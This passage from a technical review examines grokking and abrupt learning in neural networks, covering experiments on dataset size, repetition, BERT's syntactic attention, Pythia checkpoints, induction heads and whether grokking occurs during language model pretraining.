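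Larger datasets also produced more runs that learned neither set, so the decline in memorization could partly reflect harder training. A second experiment has the same limitation. Tian and colleagues trained models to lower the training loss while raising the validation loss. This was easy at $n$ = 97, where training accuracy was near 100% and validation accuracy near zero. At $n$ = 1997, both accuracies were near zero, so solutions of any kind had become hard to find, not just those that fit only the training data.

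The theory fits the results with fresh data. Training and test examples then impose practically the same constraints, so the two regions nearly coincide and grokking is impossible. A model can still take a long time to reach the shared region, and the theory does not explain how long that plateau lasts.

### A large dataset with rare cases

A large dataset can still contain too few examples of one kind. *Grokking Explained* (Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2025) argues that the underlying cause of grokking is a difference between the training and test distributions, and that small training sets are just one way to produce that difference.

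One experiment used a classification task with four classes, each made up of two clusters of points. Some training sets contained few examples from certain clusters, which kept their usual frequency in the test set. Networks trained without these clusters stayed on a plateau in test performance, but restoring a few examples produced grokking. Grokking occurred even with 4,000 or 5,000 training examples when the rare clusters were a small fraction of their usual size.

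This result weakens the claim that grokking needs a small dataset, but not the claim that it needs limited data, because data can be plentiful overall but scarce for the part of the task that the network learns late. For example, if one cluster in each class has 1% as many examples as the other, a set of 4,000 has only 10 examples of each rare cluster, compared with 990 of each common one. Carvalho and colleagues also multiplied all initial weights by eight, which can itself make grokking more likely by making early training lazier.

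### Plateaus on a fixed dataset

Fixed data can also produce the plateau typical of fresh data, rather than grokking. In the image task of Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, both losses stalled for hundreds of epochs and then fell together. With ten times the weight decay, five of ten runs succeeded, down from seven. When training was extended to 3,000 epochs, all runs eventually improved, whichever learning-rate schedule they used.

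Hoffmann and colleagues found the same pattern using a training method close to that of Nanda and colleagues. The input is four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each with 11 possible values. If exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is odd, the correct output is $c$, and otherwise it is $d$. They trained a one-layer transformer on a fixed 30% of the 14,641 possible inputs, using the whole training set in every step and a weight decay of 1. Three of five runs made the jump within 10,000 epochs, and training and test accuracy rose together.

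This fixed dataset probably did not lead to grokking because it was hard to fit the training examples without also getting unseen inputs right. There are only 121 combinations of $a$ and $b$, and each occurs in the training set with about 36 combinations of $c$ and $d$. A model that memorized the right choice for each combination of $a$ and $b$ would also be right on nearly all unseen inputs. Memorizing complete inputs would have been difficult, because there were 4,392 of them and the model had only about 3,000 weights in its attention layer and MLP.

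### How repetition shortens a plateau

Repeated data can also help a model leave a plateau. *The emergence of sparse attention* examines two forms of repetition in the toy model where one relevant token is hidden among $T$ tokens of dimension $d$. In-context repetition places the relevant token in the sequence $B$ times. Cross-sample repetition uses the same special token as the relevant one in a share $p$ of all sequences. The plateau then has a length roughly proportional to

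$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{B} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}.$$

Repeating the relevant token $B$ times in a context of $T$ tokens shortens the plateau because uniform attention then gives its copies a combined $B/T$ of the total weight, instead of the $1/T$ a single copy would get. With four copies, the plateau is about a quarter as long.

Cross-sample repetition works through the output weights, which have to learn something before attention can improve. They learn to handle the special token quickly because it recurs often. This gives attention a useful signal, and better attention then speeds up learning for all other tokens. With $d = 64$, using the special token in half of the sequences shortens the plateau by about three quarters, while using it in a tenth shortens it by only 17%.

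Transformers showed similar effects on associative recall, the task of finding a token's partner in a list of pairs. In-context repetition made learning up to about four times as fast, and cross-sample repetition up to about twice as fast, even when the test sequences contained no repetition.

Too much repetition led to overfitting. When the query token occurs several times in the context, a model can often succeed by choosing the most frequent value, but this strategy fails on test sequences without repeats. With heavy repetition, test accuracy began to rise only late in training, a pattern the researchers compare to grokking. They attribute the recovery to the few training sequences without repetition, which still push the model toward the general solution. As in Carvalho and colleagues' experiments, the delay arises because the training data rarely contain the cases that matter in the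 test.

### Repeating whole examples

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, repeated complete training examples instead of tokens. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied how many of them were distinct. In one task, a transformer with 35 million parameters multiplied two numbers between 1 and 1 million and gave the result modulo 67. After 600 million training examples, the results were:

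| Distinct examples | Average number of uses | Models with at least 50% accuracy | Models with 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 or 10 million | 60–600 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 25 million | 24 | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | About 1 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The successful models improved in sudden steps, with a plateau just above 50% accuracy before the last step. Models with unlimited data always answered 0 and were right about 3% of the time. After 2 billion training examples, 5 of the 19 models with 100 million distinct examples had fully learned the task, but none of the models with unlimited data had learned it still. Fresh data can therefore keep a model on a plateau for longer than researchers can train it.

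Repeating only a small part of the data also helped. On the task of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, Charton and Kempe drew a quarter of the training examples from a fixed random set of 50,000 and generated the rest afresh. On average, the models learned to recognize 67 of the divisors from 1 to 100, compared with 25 when all the data were fresh. Choosing the repeated examples carefully brought little or no benefit. Models did much worse when repeated and new examples came in separate batches instead of being mixed in every batch.

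Charton and Kempe distinguish their results from grokking because they saw no delay in generalization and used millions of examples. In an experiment on the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, with 200,000 distinct examples, the test loss of all ten models levelled off after about 10 passes over the data. In four of them, training and test loss then dropped together, and accuracy rose above 95%. The other six began to overfit before any such drop and stayed at about 2% accuracy. Overfitting comes before generalization in grokking, but here it seemed to prevent generalization. But these runs lasted at most 150 epochs, so they do not rule out grokking much later in training.

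Charton and Kempe do not know why repeating the exact same example helps. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) attributes the faster learning on smaller, repeated datasets to sampling biases. The toy model with a recurring token offers a related explanation, in which uneven data let one part of a solution develop early and help the rest. That explanation does not directly account for the multiplication results, where the repeated examples were chosen at random.

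Repetition has mixed effects in language models too. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) used repeated documents for 10% of the training tokens and varied how often each one recurred, so more repeats meant fewer distinct documents. The loss on unseen text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. In contrast, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repetition substantially improved learning when models trained on long worked-out chains of reasoning. The two findings do not conflict, because the second comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

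### Tests for a particular run

When test performance rises suddenly, a researcher can plot the training and test losses to classify the run, and use other tests to help identify the cause.

| Test | Expected in abrupt learning | Expected in grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Plot training and test loss | Both stay high and then fall together | Training loss falls early, test loss much later |
| Train again with fresh data | The plateau and the joint drop remain | The gap between training and test loss disappears |
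| Increase the size of the dataset | The plateau remains and may get longer | The delay shortens and eventually disappears |
| Remove weight decay | The drop usually still occurs | Generalization often comes later or not at all |
| Supply the right attention map | Training and test loss fall sooner | Test loss falls sooner after the model has fitted its data |

The loss curves should cover the whole run. Separate curves for different outputs, such as one for each digit in five-digit addition, can show drops that are hard to see in the average.

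Retraining with fresh data shows whether the task has a plateau even when no examples repeat. If training and test loss drop together in the new run, the original run may still have been grokking, since all three of Nanda and colleagues' tasks showed a joint drop with fresh data and grokking with limited data. Failure to learn from fresh data is also inconclusive, because the new run may be too short, as in the multiplication experiment.

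Researchers who change the size of the dataset should keep the types of examples in the same proportions, because otherwise a change in coverage can look like an effect of size. If the task has a limited number of possible inputs, training on a larger share of them is the closest substitute for fresh data.

Removing weight decay is a less reliable test for grokking. Some networks grok without it, so a run that still improves late may be a case of grokking. Rounding errors can also stop other networks from generalizing.

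Researchers can supply the attention map only if they know the ideal pattern. Otherwise, they can lower the attention temperature, which is a cruder method. Better attention can shorten both loss plateaus and the delay in grokking, so faster learning shows only that attention was a bottleneck. Researchers still need the training loss to tell which kind of delay it caused.

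## Abrupt learning in language model pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a language model. The model learns to predict tokens in a very large collection of text, usually passing over it about once. Most batches are therefore new to the model, so pretraining is much closer to online training than to training on a small fixed dataset. If the model's progress on some ability plateaus, it should plateau on both training and test text.

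The resemblance is not perfect, because some documents and many phrases recur. The loss curve also differs from those of small artificial tasks. The total loss in pretraining rarely has a visible plateau, and it falls even during the early phase when the model repeatedly outputs the same few tokens.

### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain the smooth curve by the sheer number of things a language model learns. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or an algorithm, and that a model has either learned a piece or not. Some pieces are useful far more often than others. Suppose that the $k$-th most useful piece helps with a share $p_k$ of all predictions, and that learning it lowers the loss on those predictions from $b$ to $a$. A model that has learned the first $n$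 pieces then has the loss

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}, \qquad L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly usefulness declines and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the shares add up to one. The loss falls smoothly with $n$, although each piece arrives all at once.

If rarer pieces take proportionally longer to learn, the number of pieces learned after $S$ steps grows as $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, doubling the training time adds 64% more pieces and removes 18% of the remaining excess loss. The hundredth piece matters for only about 0.05% of predictions. If learning it lowered the loss on those predictions by 2 nats, the average loss would fall by 0.001 nats.

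Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 parity problems, each with its own 3 relevant bits out of 100. Extra input bits specified which problem to solve, and some problems appeared much more often than others. The loss on each problem plateaued and then dropped. Because the drops came at different times, the total loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several pieces of knowledge, though knowledge models acquire gradually would produce the same pattern. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps.

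### A search for hidden drops

To find sudden changes under a smooth curve, researchers usually choose an ability in advance and measure it throughout training. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA that does not need this choice. It splits the loss by example and also by direction of movement in the space of weights. Between two checkpoints, the change in the loss on example $x$ is approximately

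$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle.$$

For each direction $b$, the first factor is the slope of the example's loss along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along it. Kangaslahti and colleagues use the directions in which the loss curves most sharply and add a correction for this curvature. They then group examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

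POLCA was first tested on a three-layer transformer that added three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that require carrying a 1. In the best of those groups, 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. More than a third of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat.

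In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the groups of tokens often matched grammatical patterns, such as nouns that rename the noun before them. The curves for some groups dropped suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

A drop along one direction is not necessarily a sudden gain in ability, because movement in other directions can offset it. The researchers also discarded tokens whose loss rose along the direction being studied, about half of the tokens in the Wikipedia model, which makes drops easier to find. The results are good evidence that a smooth total loss can hide sharper changes, but not that most learning in a language model is abrupt.

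### Syntax in BERT

Sometimes a sudden change is large enough to show in the total loss. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, on Wikipedia and books. The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 with all three random seeds.

The drop had two stages. First, some attention heads began to specialize in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object. Chen and colleagues measured this by checking how often a word's grammatical partner could be identified from the attention maps. Shortly afterwards, the model improved on BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes an item if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability.

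To test whether the first stage caused the second, they added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j).$$

Here $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between the two words in any head. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative one promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

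| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing syntactic attention removed the clear jump in grammatical ability. General damage to the model does not easily explain this, because promoting syntactic attention raised the loss even more but left the BLiMP score unchanged. Still, Chen and colleagues' word "necessary" is a little strong. The model with suppressed attention scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it learned some grammar in another way.

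Briefly suppressing syntactic attention slightly improved the model, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. With suppression, the loss had an earlier drop at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. Syntactic attention still appeared suddenly when they lifted the suppression well before that drop, but not when they lifted it afterwards. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models. An early solution can therefore delay a later one or prevent it from forming.

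### Random arrival times in Pythia

BERT's syntactic attention appeared at about the same time in every run, but the timing of other abilities varies much more. Besides their synthetic tasks, Baherwani and colleagues studied published Pythia checkpoints at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. They used one prompt to test each of four abilities: copying a string, completing a word that occurred earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. For each ability, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most probable.

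Models of the same size learned the same ability at very different times, and some small models never learned it. Larger models learned abilities earlier on average. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned the copying task. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so the suddenness does not come from scoring answers as only right or wrong.

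Baherwani and colleagues then inserted the attention maps from the first successful checkpoint into the checkpoint before it, leaving all other weights unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much each map raised the probability of the correct token. Inserting the maps of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the improvement. In the task with two people, one head attended mainly to "John" before the jump and mainly to "Mary", the correct answer, afterwards.

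This experiment extends the attention experiments on artificial tasks to real language models. The earlier checkpoint could already do most of the remaining computation and mainly lacked the right attention maps. However, most of the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment shows only what was missing just before the jump, not what held the model back for the many thousands of steps before that. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final test. On the copying task, different prompts shared more of their top heads than expected by chance, but the overlap was far from complete.

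### Success that depends on the seed

A capability can seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size when success depends partly on the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds per model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

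Because training hundreds of large models would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an existing family of language models, and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and output layer with random ones. They did this 80 times and continued training each version on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 5% exam questions, most of the versions with half a billion parameters scored near zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher.

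The two clusters also appeared in the loss on the exam answers, but the ordinary pretraining loss varied smoothly from seed to seed. A forecast based on pretraining loss would have missed the difference. The clusters differed mostly in the ability to answer in the required format, since a score of 25% takes no knowledge of the subject. The versions with 1.5 billion parameters all succeeded with 10% exam questions, but they also trained for five epochs instead of two, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

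The Pythia results suggest that some models that fail a task at the end of training would learn it if trained for longer. This is less likely in another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which they trained models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Most of the six-layer models learned the correct rule, but some scored 0% on the test because they had learned the word-order rule and applied it consistently.

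### More than one transition

Olsson and colleagues linked the formation of induction heads to a general rise in in-context learning. Two later studies suggest that this early transition is less general than it looked.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compares induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token whatever the text says. The study covers three models with about a billion active parameters, at ten checkpoints each. In the two models trained on the same web dataset, DCLM, sinks became common 10 to 20 times later than induction circuits, counted in training tokens:

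| Model | Induction circuit in place | Half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion tokens | 264 billion tokens |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion tokens or earlier | 419 billion tokens |

The first published OLMoE checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its circuit may have formed earlier and the gap may be larger. In OLMo, the share of sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart, so the change may have been fairly gradual. In Pythia 1B, which was trained on a different dataset, the sinks formed gradually.

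The induction circuit also changed after it formed, even though the ability it supports remained stable. Of all the heads in either the early or the final circuit, only about a third were in both. Some early induction heads became sinks, and other heads began performing induction later.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, intervened on the transition by training two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one of them, they ignored the loss on the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted by copying. That model was much worse than the other at repeating random sequences, and the usual sudden improvement in the loss late in a text did not occur.

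It still learned in-context tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt, such as giving Cairo for Egypt after examples of other countries and capitals. It learned them at about the same time as the ordinary model. Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers excluded prompt examples that had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model.

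The sudden transition therefore seems to concern copying more than in-context learning as a whole. But the modified model still had some weak induction heads, so the experiment does not rule out that other in-context learning abilities depend on them.

### Which training examples build induction heads

A sudden change might come from a few decisive examples that the model happens to meet at the right moment. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this with Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters. They estimated how much each training sample $z$ contributed to an induction head with

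$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla f,$$

where $f$ measures how well the head performs induction and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss. All derivatives are with respect to that head's weights.

The top 10% of samples contributed up to half of the total influence. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. When the researchers retrained the models without the most influential samples, at most 10% of all samples, the heads were delayed or weakened. Duplicating such samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had almost no effect. With either intervention, the heads eventually reached similar strength.

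The influential samples were spread evenly over the part of training studied, when the heads emerge. In another test, the heads still began to form when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples. These results are evidence against the heads depending on a few decisive examples. They fit the suggestion by Nanda and colleagues that training reinforces a useful fragment of a circuit slightly but steadily until the loss drops.

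Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that methods like the one above treat an example's influence as fixed, whereas the same example can help at one stage of training and do harm at another. In a small linear network, briefly removing an example had the largest effect when its estimated influence peaked, at the start of a new stage. In language models, the influence of tokens that form repeated patterns also changed abruptly around known transitions. Suitable examples could still be spread evenly through training while the model's sensitivity to them rises and falls.

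### Whether grokking occurs in pretraining

All the changes described so far are closer to abrupt learning than to grokking, because the model was failing at the relevant predictions even on its training text until it improved. In 2025, Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed, and that researchers had produced it on other kinds of data only by starting with greatly enlarged weights. Since then, at least two studies have reported something like grokking in language models.

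Li and colleagues examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE. They counted a training text as memorized from the point where its loss stayed low and close to its final value. They grouped texts by when this happened, grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to consistently answer them correctly, and matched the groups by similarity of content. In the matched groups, benchmark accuracy rose sharply well after the training loss had levelled off. They call this "local" grokking and say that the usual kind, in which most of the data behave alike, cannot be found in pretraining.

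Besides comparing two different kinds of task, the method has two features that weaken the claim. Each benchmark group consists of questions that the model learned at the same time, so the grouping itself produces a sharp rise in accuracy at that time. And because OLMoE trained on most texts only about once, a text could count as memorized if its loss was low before the model had trained on it, although that low loss would reflect generalization.

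Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize Li and colleagues for having no validation split and for testing models only after extra fine-tuning. For a closer comparison, they trained models of 35 million to 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on BLiMP. For each pair of sentences, they identified the short phrase that shows the grammatical contrast, such as "this sketch" against "this sketches". They then separated pairs with a phrase that appeared word for word in the training text from pairs without one.

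On five kinds of grammar, the main 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the others. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the delay. A sixth kind that passed the selection criteria showed no delay.

The random splits rule out group size as the cause, but differences in difficulty could still explain the result. Phrases that occur in web text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner. The split also counts a phrase as exposed if it occurs anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if that is after the model has learned the contrast. More importantly, the training loss was still falling smoothly, so the model had not fitted its training data before it generalized. Muckatira and colleagues call the result an analogue and contrast it with the long gap in classical grokking.

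Neither report therefore shows grokking in the strict sense, but it could still occur in a small part of the data. Documents that recur many times, or rare cases of a common pattern, could create the necessary conditions there, and an average over all text would hide the effect.

### Foreseeing new abilities

The total loss is a good guide to how much better a model will predict text on average, but not to which abilities it will gain next. Curves for individual abilities are more informative, though mainly after the ability has appeared. In the Pythia runs, the probability of the right answer was very low both in models that were about to succeed and in models that never did.

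Internal measurements can give earlier warning. In BERT, syntactic attention appeared before the grammar scores improved, so a researcher tracking it would have had some notice. Such tracking works only for abilities whose mechanism is already known. POLCA can find unexpected changes, but it uses checkpoints from the whole run, so it works in retrospect.

The order in which models learn abilities may be easier to predict than the timing. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites several explanations of this order, including how often a skill is useful and which other skills it builds on. It also cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A model that has learned all the components of a dangerous or useful task is therefore more likely to improve suddenly at that task than one that has not, whatever its total loss.

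When the outcome depends on the random seed, a forecast should give a probability. Zhao and colleagues' results on addition suggest one way to estimate it, because a few models succeeded at sizes well below those at which success was typical. But such early successes are easy to miss with only a few runs. If each run has a 10% chance of acquiring an ability, ten independent runs will all fail about 35% of the time, and developers rarely train a large model even twice.
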